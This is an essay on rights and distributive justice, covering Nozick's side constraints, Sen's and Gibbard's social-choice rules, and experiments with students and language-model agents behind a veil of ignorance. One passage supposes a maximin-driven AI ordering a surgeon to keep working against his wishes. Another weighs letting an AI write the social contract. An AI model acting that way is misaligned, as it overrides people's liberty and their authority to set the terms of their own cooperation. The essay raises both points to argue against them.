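### Giving up a right by contract

A and B could avoid this loss by making a deal in which one of them waives a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boxer, who waives the right not to be hit on the nose by agreeing to a match. If society would otherwise choose X, B can agree not to insist on Z over W, and both get W, which they prefer to X. If society would otherwise choose Z, A can agree not to insist on X over Y, and both get Y.

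Nozick has good reason to allow such contracts, but they may be hard to keep. The two readers could agree that only the prude will read the book. Each would then do better by cheating, since the prude would rather not read his copy and the other man would rather read his. To enforce the agreement, a court would have to find out what both men read at home.

Gibbard tried to build waivers into the rule for social choice itself. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, sets out his definition. Someone's right to *x* over *y* lapses if there is another available option *z* such that:

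- the person likes *y* at least as much as *z*; and
- a chain of options leads from *z* to *x*, in which each option beats the next, either because everyone prefers it or because somebody else prefers it and has a right to it.

Under Gibbard's rule, A's right to X over Y lapses because insisting on X could leave A with Z, which A likes less than Y. Everyone prefers W to X, and B prefers Z to W and has a right to Z over W, so the others can move society from X to W and then to Z. B's right lapses for the same reason. Everyone prefers Y to Z, and A has a right to X over Y, so insisting on Z could leave B with X, which B likes less than W. With both rights gone, only unanimous preferences can rule out options. They rule out X and Z, leaving W and Y, the two options that Nozick's solution removes.

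Karni shows that Gibbard's rule can reward people for misstating their preferences. Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, both stay single, because Edwin has a right to remain single. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin loses that right, because insisting on it would lead to her marrying the judge, the outcome he likes least. Under the rule, he then marries her. He could respond by pretending that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. He would then regain his right, and Angelina would marry the judge, the outcome they both like least, unless she dropped her pretence.

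The rule also makes Edwin's right depend on an option that nobody chooses. If the judge leaves town, Edwin can stay single whatever Angelina says.

More basically, Gibbard's rule fits poorly with Nozick's historical view of justice because it infers a waiver from people's preferences, whether or not they have agreed to anything. On Nozick's view, a thief does not own what his victims could have given him, and by the same reasoning, people keep a right that they could have traded away but did not. A planner may therefore offer A and B a contract but may not impose its terms unless they agree.

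### Three ways to include rights in an objective

Write *S* for the set of available options, *U*(*x*) for the sum of everyone's well-being under option *x*, and *V*(*x*) for the number of rights violations under *x*, whoever commits them, with graver ones counting for more. Write *S*\* for the options in *S* that the planner can bring about without violating anyone's rights. Three possible designs are then:

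- **Welfare alone:** choose *x* from *S* to maximise *U*(*x*).
- **Welfare with a penalty:** choose *x* from *S* to maximise *U*(*x*) − *pV*(*x*), where *p* is the penalty for one violation.
- **Welfare within constraints:** choose *x* from *S*\* to maximise *U*(*x*).

Here are some figures for well-being that fit the rankings of A and B:

| Option | A | B | Sum | Violations | Sum with a penalty of 4 | Sum with a penalty of 10 |
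|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| X | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A planner who considers only welfare picks W and overrides B's right. If overriding the right carries a penalty of 4, the planner still picks W, because 11 is more than 9. With any penalty above 6, the planner picks X, as a planner who works within constraints would. A constraint may therefore seem to be only a very large penalty.

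### One violation to prevent several

Nozick explains why penalties and constraints differ. A mob enraged by a crime is about to rampage through part of a town, killing and burning. Officials could calm the mob by punishing a man they know to be innocent. Suppose the man would die and the mob would otherwise kill five people. Suppose also that each death lowers the welfare score by 100 and violates one right, which carries a further penalty of *p*. The officials compare −100 − *p* with −500 − 5*p*. Punishing the innocent man scores higher by 400 + 4*p*, so increasing the penalty strengthens the case for punishing him.

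Nozick calls this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" because it judges outcomes by total rights violations instead of total happiness. He instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. Under the third design, the officials may not punish the innocent man. They can send police or warn the residents, but if that fails, five people will die.

One could change the penalty to count only violations by the officials themselves. With a penalty of 1,000, punishing the innocent man scores −1,100 and refusing scores −500, so they refuse. But if the mob would kill twelve people, refusing scores −1,200, so they punish him. An infinite penalty would prevent this, and Nozick admits that one can express constraints as goals this way. He calls such devices "gimmicky", since a goal that gives infinite weight to "my doing something" is effectively a constraint.

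Nozick also does not think that people treat freedom from rights violations as their highest goal. Most would rather live in a good society where others sometimes violate their rights than alone on a desert island where nobody could.

Nozick asks whether it is irrational to care so much about rights and yet refuse to minimise violations of them. He answers with Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Kant did not tell people to minimise how often anyone is treated that way. Nozick also rejects the two assumptions that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are needed for constraints to look paradoxical: that killing is wrong because of its bad results, and that we can add up bad results across different people.

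This makes his position consistent, but it does not prove that the innocent man has a right that outweighs five lives. Nozick's main argument is that each person has only one life, and that the man gets nothing in return for losing his. But each of the mob's victims also has only one life. The constraint depends instead on the difference between killing someone and failing to save someone. People who think this difference matters less than Nozick does will find the penalty more attractive.

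### Rights among the goals

In later work, Sen proposed that a society should count respect for rights among its goals and balance it against the others. This is more flexible than a single penalty, since people can give different weights to different rights and extra weight to violations they would commit themselves. It also gives everyone a reason to protect other people's rights, which a constraint alone does not.

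Suppose a gang is beating up a stranger, and a woman could scare them off by breaking into a parked car and sounding the horn. If respecting rights is one of her goals, the beating clearly matters more than a broken window. But if rights are strict constraints, it seems she must leave the car alone, which is very hard to believe.

Nozick has a partial reply. He allows people to treat rights as goals as well as constraints, so a planner could try to reduce violations by others as long as the planner violates nobody's rights. In his discussion of risk, he also allows some acts that infringe a right without the holder's consent if whoever does them pays full compensation. The woman could then break the window and pay for it. But he also says that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means", and he returns to stricter property rights when he discusses distributive justice. In any case,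 no payment could compensate the innocent man for his death.

The constraint is harder to defend when respecting it would allow a catastrophe. If punishing one innocent person were the only way to save a million people, few would be sure that the officials should refuse. Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

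A planner could lift the constraint only when the alternative is bad enough, say 1,000 deaths. The planner would then have to let 999 people die rather than kill one innocent person, but could kill that person to save 1,000. Nozick himself says that a tool is still a tool if a friend lends it to you on condition that you use it in a certain way unless a great deal is at stake. By the same reasoning, people whose rights give way at 1,000 deaths are still, to that extent, resources for others. Someone who accepts the exception can say that it is justified in an emergency, but can no longer say that nobody may ever sacrifice one person for others.

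### Acts that might violate a right

The third design assumes that a planner can tell which options violate rights. In practice, almost any act might violate someone's rights, since a driver may hit a pedestrian and a train may derail. If even the smallest chance of a violation rules out an act, *S*\* is probably empty. If an act is ruled out only when it is certain to violate a right, people are allowed to play Russian roulette on strangers.

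Nozick considers a limit based on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a right. If the limit were one cent, a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage would reach it, and a short drive might well break the rule. A higher limit would seem arbitrary unless something besides the size of the risk explained it. Nozick says nobody has yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

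Small risks also add up. If a planner takes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of violating someone's rights, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent. Limiting the risk of each decision therefore does little to limit the total risk.

A society could require compensation for a risky act instead of forbidding it. Paying everyone at risk would be fairest, but working out the payments would be very expensive. Paying only people who are harmed would be cheaper, but money cannot make up for a death, and some people who impose risks could not afford to pay. Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since everyone gains the same freedom. Nozick points out, however, that a child who dies in an accident has gained little from such an agreement.

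He observes that people allow mining and railways because these activities are valuable enough, although their risks may be no smaller than those of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. This seems reasonable, but it makes what the constraint forbids depend partly on how much good an activity does. So for risky acts, a planner cannot decide what rights forbid before considering welfare.

### When everyone prefers the violation

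In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) extended the conflict with unanimity beyond rights, proving that it can arise whenever a social ranking gives weight to anything besides people's well-being. Suppose each person has the same well-being under two policies, but the ranking places the first higher, perhaps because under the second the police secretly read people's letters. Now give everyone under the second policy slightly more of something they all want. If the extra amount is small enough, the ranking will still place the first policy higher, although everyone is better off under the second.

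If two people each have well-being of 10 under either policy, and the second policy incurs a penalty of 4 for reading letters, the first policy scores 20 and the second scores 16. If both people gain 1 under the second policy, its score rises to 18, so it still ranks below the first even though both people are better off under it. The third design conflicts with unanimity even more sharply, because it rules out the second policy however much everyone gains.

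The proof assumes that the ranking gives each state a numerical score and that a tiny change in the amount of one good cannot make that score jump. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden and the legal scholar Howard Chang objected that the proof does not prevent different societies from using different welfare formulas for reasons unrelated to welfare. For example, one country might maximise the sum and another the smallest share because of their different histories. In a reply published under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but said that this did not affect the views they were criticising. People who think that punishments should fit crimes, or that rewards should follow merit, want those things to count within a single society. Rawls's priority for liberty also applies within a single society.

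Kaplow and Shavell conclude that nobody who accepts the Pareto principle can accept any of these views. Sen drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own result, that people with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle. In 1976 he suggested that people who respect each other's rights might not want all their preferences to count. The order X, Y, Z, W respects the choices of both A and B. If B therefore asks society to ignore B's preference for W over X, the first step of the cycle disappears and X ranks first. Suzumura shows that one such person is enough, provided that the rights do not already conflict with each other. The order Z, W, X, Y also respects both choices and would rank Z first, so Sen's method gives the same two options as Nozick's.

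Sen's suggestion is convincing when a preference is about somebody else's private life, as with the two readers. It helps less against Kaplow and Shavell, whose proof requires only that everybody wants a little more of some ordinary good. A defender of rights can reply that people who prefer the second policy can let the police read their letters, and that police who have this consent violate no right. But the police may be unable to ask everyone, or to ask without revealing the secret. If they act anyway, they rely on their own estimate of what people would accept, and the proof assumes that this estimate is correct. If it is correct and asking is impossible, a planner who respects the right leaves everyone worse off, including the people whose letters stay private.

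## Experiments on the rules people and AI agents choose

Rawls argues that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose to make the worst off as well off as possible. Nozick says most people accept that whether shares are fair depends partly on how they came about. Walzer holds that ideas about fair shares differ between societies. These claims are partly factual and may be wrong, and researchers have tested them, first on people and more recently on AI agents.

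### Five students and four principles

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, published early results from an experiment on the veil. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the whole series, which ran in the United States, Canada and Poland. In each session, five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income. They could suggest their own, but the researchers gave them four to start with:

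- **Maximin:** choose the distribution with the highest minimum income.
- **Highest average:** choose the distribution with the highest average income.
- **Floor constraint:** choose the highest average among distributions that give everyone at least a set amount.
- **Range constraint:** choose the highest average among distributions that keep the gap between richest and poorest below a set amount.

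The students first had to pass a test on the principles. Each then made four practice choices, drawing a slip from a bag after each one to find out their income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income, and the slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles. The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the researchers paid the students from a distribution that fitted the principle they chose, again giving each student a random place in it. If the group could not agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

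A sample problem from the students' booklet shows how the principles differ. Each row lists what households in five income classes would receive. The averages in the last column assume that these classes contain 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of households, from the highest class to the lowest.

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
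| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $20,750 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $19,150 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $19,850 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,050 |

Maximin selects distribution 4, the highest average selects distribution 1, a floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a maximum gap of $15,000 selects distribution 2. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 gives the poorest households $1,000 more but takes $2,000 from each household in the middle.

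Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose maximin. Ten chose the highest average, and about three quarters chose a floor constraint. One student said "I don't want to see people starve to death", but also did not want a social policy to limit their own income. Others worried that a high floor would leave people with little reason to work.

The philosopher R. M. Hare had already argued that Rawls's reasons support insurance rather than maximin. People insure their houses because losing one without being able to replace it would be a calamity, but they do not spend everything they can to make the worst outcome slightly better. The students seem to have reasoned the same way.

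The result is less damaging to Rawls than it looks, because he recommends maximin only when the other options could lead to something intolerable. In these experiments, a student who drew a bad slip might earn 60 cents instead of $1.30. Nobody had to live with the result for a lifetime, so the strains of commitment were also absent. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that they could not turn their payments into lifetime incomes, but they tried to make the worst outcome more prominent. In some sessions they lowered the floors and raised the ceilings, and in others they gave students a $40 credit and had them choose how to share losses from it. These changes did not make maximin popular, since only one group in the whole series chose it.

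The students' choice is also close to the guarantee of adequate means that Rawls later accepted as a reasonable alternative to the difference principle. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that the difference principle is the obvious choice behind a veil, but much less against Rawls's wider theory. It does not test the priority of liberty, because the principles concerned only income.

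The floor constraint was the most popular principle at every site, but groups set the floor at different levels. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, just above the experiment's poverty line of $10,000. In Poland, which then had a communist government, it was about $19,700. Only nine Polish groups set a floor, so the difference is weak evidence about culture. Wolf and Lenger likewise found in *Choosing Inequality*, a later voting experiment, that people generally accept stark inequality if everyone has a strong income floor.

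### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

All of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose without knowing their future incomes, so the experiment does not show how much the veil changed their choices. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) compared people who knew their position with people who did not. Its five online studies recruited 2,508 participants and analysed the answers of 2,101.

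Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in a computer game. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. An AI assistant would either collect trees for the players who started with the greatest disadvantage or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the best positions. Some participants chose which rule the assistant would follow before they learned their own position, and others chose afterwards.

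In a study of 890 people, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the most disadvantaged by 2.6. If half of those who knew their position made this choice, for example, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would. The veil multiplied the odds by 9.3 in a smaller first study and by 2.2 in a version where participants moved a character around a virtual forest. It still multiplied them by 4.5 when participants knew that the other players were bots.

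The effect was not statistically reliable when the researchers kept the bar charts but called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B". That study had only 235 participants, so it may have missed a real effect. But the first study was about the same size and found a large effect, so the words "most disadvantaged" may have influenced people's choices, in addition to their not knowing their own position.

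These results are compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules. Someone who wanted the highest average with a guaranteed minimum could not choose that, and might well have chosen to help the most disadvantaged instead. The study therefore shows that the veil makes people care more about the most disadvantaged, but not that they would choose maximin if a guaranteed minimum were also an option.

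Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would keep to their choice. After the game, they gave participants new positions and asked them whether they would choose the same rule again. In the study of 890 people, some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged, had benefited from it, and now had a good position that gave them a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position.

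Rawls would welcome this result, because he thinks people must be able to keep the agreement they make. But part of the difference may come from who was in each group. The people who had known their position were disadvantaged themselves when they chose to help the disadvantaged. Many were probably acting out of self-interest, which would help explain why they switched when their interests changed. Choosing behind the veil also did not make people more likely to keep every rule. Among those who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible and then moved to a bad position, only 29 per cent kept the rule if they had chosen behind the veil, and 33 per cent if they had not.

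Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than others when they explained their choice. In the first study, such comments accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and political views for less. People may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they had already made. Still, the figures suggest that most participants, unlike Harsanyi, did not treat the choice as a gamble. They also did not reason like Rawls's parties, who are not allowed to appeal to ideas of justice. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say that they tested a single harvesting scenario and would like to see whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other cultures.

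### Six dollars from luck or from work

To test Nozick's claim about history, researchers have to keep the shares the same and change only how they came about. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes several such experiments. In one from 2007, students chose how much to invest and received a rate of return they could not control. The researchers then paired the students, and each proposed how to divide what the pair had made.

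Suppose one student invests 100 at a rate that turns it into 400, and another invests 200 that stays at 200. Together they have 600. The researchers distinguish three views:

- **Egalitarian:** neither luck nor choice justifies inequality, so each should get 300.
- **Meritocratic:** choices justify inequality but luck does not, so they should get 200 and 400, in proportion to what they invested.
- **Libertarian:** both choices and luck justify inequality, so they should keep 400 and 200.

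A substantial share of the students held each view. But the students were dividing money that was partly their own, so they had a reason to favour the view that left them with more money. Almås and colleagues therefore ran later experiments in which people with nothing to gain divided the money. They paid workers on an online labour market to do a task, matched them in pairs, and gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. The $6 went to the winner of a lottery in some pairs and to the more productive worker in others. A member of the public then decided whether to move some of the money to the other worker.

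Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians whatever its cause, but people in both countries accepted much more when it came from performance. On a scale where 0 is an equal split and 100 leaves everything with one worker, performance raised accepted inequality by about 20 points in the United States and 15 in Norway. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway had many more egalitarians.

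*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in September 2026. Participants could leave one worker with $6 and the other with nothing, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. For some pairs, redistribution after a lottery reduced the total, so the options were $6 and nothing, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each.

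Equality and maximin both imply an equal split in all three cases. A planner who maximises the sum is indifferent when redistribution is free, and leaves the $6 alone when redistribution is wasteful. Participants followed neither pattern, and the cause of the inequality affected their decisions far more than the cost of reducing it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they left an average inequality of 0.366 after a lottery and 0.678 when the better worker had earned the money. When redistribution after a lottery was wasteful, the average rose only to 0.417.

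This supports Nozick's claim that most people think history matters, but it does not support his theory. Nozick thinks that people may keep what they win in a fair lottery, as long as everyone was entitled to what they staked. On average, participants took more from lottery winners than other participants took from workers who had performed better. That fits reward by merit, a principle that is both historical and patterned. On Nozick's theory, the workers' entitlements also depend on what they had been promised. If they had agreed that an outsider would settle the final payments, nobody was entitled to the $6 until the outsider had decided.

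Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about half of the participants lean towards meritocracy, around 30 per cent towards egalitarianism and just under 20 per cent towards libertarianism. These shares are approximate, because each person decided about only one pair and the researchers had to compare groups rather than classify individuals. At least 37 per cent of those deciding after a lottery must have left some inequality, since average inequality was 0.366, so the libertarian share cannot include them all. Someone who changes a split of $6 and $0 to $4.50 and $1.50 does not fit neatly into any of the three types. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) find that most of their respondents hold intermediate positions like this one, and that fewer are strictly egalitarian or libertarian.

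### Norway and Shanghai

The 60-country study also gives the best evidence on whether views of fairness vary with culture. People disagreed mainly about luck. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, while people in China and India were much more willing to accept inequality caused by a lottery. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* puts Norway and China at opposite ends of the range. People outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck than people inside it but less from performance, so the cause of inequality made less difference to them.

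A separate experiment found a similar contrast when the workers were children. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* reports that when two children had done the same task but only one had been rewarded, 62 per cent of adults in Norway and 19 per cent in Shanghai gave the children equal amounts. The difference remained after the researchers took account of income, education and whether the adults were parents.

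These findings fit Walzer's claim that societies differ, but they leave it unclear which view is a country's shared understanding, since 62 per cent of Norwegians equalise the children's earnings and 38 per cent do not. A cash bonus for an online task also has much less social meaning than medical care or public office. The researchers do not yet know why the countries differ, though Almås mentions culture as one possible cause and plans to study religious beliefs.

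People who agree about fairness may still disagree about taxes, so one cannot tell from a vote against a tax which principle of justice the voter holds. Two meritocrats may agree that hard work deserves a reward, but one may believe that most rich people worked for their money and the other that most were lucky. People around the world tend to believe that inequality comes more from luck than from merit. Almås and colleagues found that both views of fairness and beliefs about the causes of inequality help to explain attitudes to redistribution.

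### Whether a popular principle is fair

Even if everyone agreed that performance justifies higher pay, they could be wrong, as many white Americans were about slavery in 1858. Experiments can still count against a theory of justice where it relies on facts. For instance, if hardly anyone could keep an agreement to help the worst off, Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment would fail.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also think that laboratory experiments can help to discover what is fair, because philosophers who reason alone cannot escape their own interests and experience. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined an impartial choice but came to different conclusions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer would rather watch real groups choose under impartial conditions. They accept that these choices have moral weight only if they do not simply reflect the students' backgrounds, and only if the group's decision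 reflects what its members prefer.

This is a sensible way to check whether a choice was impartial, but it assumes that an impartial choice settles what is fair, which Nozick denies. If Nadia is entitled to the money she earned by selling furniture, five strangers do not gain a right to divide it by forgetting who she is, even if they all agree. An experiment behind a veil cannot resolve his objection, because it leaves out the facts on which he bases it.

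Rawls can also use this evidence, because he tests principles against people's considered convictions, and many people seem to believe that earned and unearned income differ. A theory that ignored this belief would need a good explanation of why so many people are mistaken. Rawls takes it into account by saying that people are entitled to what fair rules promised them for their work. But his principles apply to the basic structure of society, and how people divide one bonus between two strangers reveals little about which tax system they would choose for a whole society.

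### A rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes. They used a ten-round investment game for four players. In each round, players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60 per cent. A rule determines how much of the fund each player gets back.

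The first experiment had 756 players and compared three rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, whatever people put in. The libertarian rule returns each player's contribution with its growth. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so those who started with little can do as well as those who started with a lot.

Suppose that one player receives 10 coins and puts in 5, while three others receive 4 each and put in all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

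| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule had a weakness. Under strict equality, players could benefit from the fund without contributing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the inequality they started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richer player did not, which left less for everyone.

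The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, and used these simulated players to train a system that designed rules. The rule it learned was broadly liberal egalitarian, because it rewarded people for the fraction of their coins that they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

New groups of people played under the learned rule and one of the original three, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The learned rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against strict equality, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, where one player had 10 coins and the others no more than 4 each, it won 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split.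 The researchers also trained human referees to design payments for groups in which one player had 10 coins and the others 4. Players preferred the learned rule to the referees by 63.3 per cent to 36.7.

These players knew their positions when they voted, so the result does not show what they would have chosen behind a veil of ignorance. Three poorer players could also outvote a richer one, but rules that favoured the poorer players did not always win. The researchers trained one system on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When starting amounts were unequal, it paid mainly the poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 per cent of voters preferred the rule learned from human behaviour.

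The game leaves out Nozick's main question because the researchers hand out the coins and nobody has earned them. A majority vote would not settle the matter for Rawls either, because he would ask whether the 45.5 per cent who voted against the learned rule had reason to accept it. The experiment is better evidence about incentives, since it shows that a rule can reduce inequality and still lose the vote if people who start with more have no reason to contribute under it.

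### AI agents behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents ran on language models and were told to act as university students. They ranked the four principles, made practice choices, discussed the principles in turn and voted. The researchers compared 33 groups of agents with 34 of the original student groups, then varied the models and the language of the instructions.

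| Groups | Maximin | Floor constraint | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 student groups | 1 | 23 | 3 | 7 |
| 33 AI groups, main comparison | 0 | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| 33 AI groups, US models | 4 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| 33 AI groups, Chinese models | 14 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, English | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, Mandarin | 1 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 AI groups, Spanish | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

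In the main comparison, the agents chose the floor constraint even more often than the students did. Deck and colleagues also conclude that the agents disagreed less, but the students' seven failures to agree are probably a poor standard. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report only seven such failures in their whole series, all in Poland, where the organisers asked students to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. The difference in how often they chose the floor constraint is smaller among groups that reached agreement, at 23 of 27 student groups and 29 of 30 AI groups.

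The variation between models is more striking. Groups that ran on Chinese models chose maximin 14 times out of 33, whereas the students almost never chose it. Groups with Spanish instructions failed to agree almost half the time. Deck and colleagues do not know what causes these differences. AI agents in general therefore cannot be said to prefer any one principle, and a vote among them should not be treated as a substitute for asking people. The original experiment is also well known, so some models may have learned its result from their training text. The agents had no income at stake, since their payments were symbolic. Deck and colleagues warn against inferring what is right from how people or AI agents behave.

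Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide goods between other people and compared their answers with those of human participants in an earlier study. One of their examples has two people and three goods. Suppose Ana values a ring at 45, a clock at 20 and a lamp at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Different ideas of fairness then lead to different divisions:

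- **Equal value:** Ana gets the lamp and Ben the ring, so each has 35, and nobody gets the clock.
- **No envy:** Ana gets the ring and Ben the clock, worth 45 and 40 to them, and neither would rather have the other's share. Nobody gets the lamp.
- **Maximin:** Ana gets the ring and Ben gets the clock and the lamp, worth 45 and 65.
- **Highest sum:** Ana gets the ring and the lamp and Ben gets the clock, worth 80 and 40.

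Hosseini and Khanna gave problems like this to four models from 2024, asking each model about each problem 100 times. People often chose the division that made the values most equal, but the models rarely did unless it also avoided envy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed divisions without envy in 51.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 43.8 per cent for people. The models used maximin mainly to choose between divisions that all avoided envy. In problems that included money, people often used it to reduce inequality, but among the models only OpenAI's GPT-4o did much the same. If the instructions did not ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise total value.

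The models' answers also depended on the form of the question. When Hosseini and Khanna gave them a list of possible divisions and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. They may not have proposed it earlier because finding such a division is harder than recognising it, and newer models may be better at finding one. But a family that asked one of these models to divide an inheritance could have received a more equal division by listing the options first.

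## What the critiques imply for an AI system's objective

Rawls's difference principle is a standard for comparing whole sets of institutions. Someone who wants an AI system to follow Rawls might tell it to make the worst-off person as well off as possible (maximin), but the system would then compare its own actions by their effects on particular people.

Suppose a hospital lets such a machine assign 100 hours of nursing a week. One patient has a well-being of 5 and is so ill that each hour adds only 0.01. The other 99 patients have a well-being of 20 each, and an hour would add 1 for any of them. The machine gives all 100 hours to the first patient, who rises to 6, and would do so however many other patients there were. Under Rawls's principle, we would instead compare health systems by what they offer the group with the worst prospects in life, and any of the 100 patients might belong to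 that group.

Maximin also doesn't protect liberty unless the designer adds a safeguard. If the sickest patient depended on a surgeon who wanted to retire, an AI system following maximin might order the surgeon to stay. A list of forbidden actions could prevent this, much as Rawls does by ranking basic liberties first. But if the system redistributed goods each time someone new became the worst off, people couldn't rely on keeping what it had given them, whereas they can under Rawls's public rules.

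Hutan Ashrafian has proposed that an AI system should write the social contract. An algorithm has no class or career to protect, so it needs no veil of ignorance to hide such facts from it. Rawls's theory gives two reasons to reject the proposal. Citizens are supposed to set the terms of their own cooperation, and they are supposed to act from a sense of justice, which takes more than obeying rules someone else has worked out. Ashrafian would let citizens change the algorithm, but they would need a fair procedure for agreeing on changes, and they could use that procedure to choose the principles directly.

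These are good reasons not to give the machine authority, but they do not show that it would reason badly about the original position. If the parties there are like Sandel's accountants, a machine can check their calculations. Citizens could then weigh its argument as they would a philosopher's.

### AI systems inside the basic structure

Most AI systems in public life have narrower tasks, such as helping to decide who gets bail, a welfare payment, a loan or a university place. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that such systems now belong to the basic structure, and that Rawls's principles therefore apply to them.

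Gabriel gives two grounds. First, a just society has to stop many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that leave some people at the mercy of others, and algorithms increasingly affect whether it succeeds. He cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that a credit score can help cause what it predicts, because a borrower labelled a risk pays more and so becomes more likely to default. Second, these systems profoundly affect people's chances in life.

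Gabriel concludes that anyone who uses AI in these roles owes citizens a public justification, and that a company's private goals are not enough. The systems must respect basic liberties, perhaps including a new right to privacy. They should also help to correct unequal starting points instead of merely ignoring race and sex. A system that makes the worst off poorer in absolute terms violates the more demanding difference principle, whatever its other benefits. A fully just system would do as much for the worst off as any alternative design could.

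This does not mean that each system should have maximin as its own objective. Suppose one lending system offers cheap loans to risky borrowers and leaves people in the poorest group with $15,000 a year each. Another charges borrowers according to risk and leaves them with $14,000 each, but the economy grows enough for the government to pay each of them a further $2,000 from taxes. The second system looks worse until we include the tax-funded payments, which bring each person's income to $16,000. A lending system whose only objective is to predict defaults accurately might therefore be part of a just set of institutions.

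Gabriel warns against relying on payments made afterwards. Self-respect is one of Rawls's primary goods, and a welfare system that treats poor claimants as suspects may damage it in a way that no payment can repair. This is a good reason to examine how each system treats people, but the difference principle still applies to the institutions taken together.

### The same figures after a gift and a theft

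Libertarians object to the information such a system uses as well as to its formula. Nadia's sale and her robbery left the same figures, and a system that uses only figures has to treat such cases alike. Suppose Lena and Marc have 10 each, and a day later Lena has 14 and Marc has 6, either because Marc gave her 4 for her birthday or because she took it from his account. The system risks undoing a gift if it moves 4 back to Marc and letting a theft stand if it doesn't.

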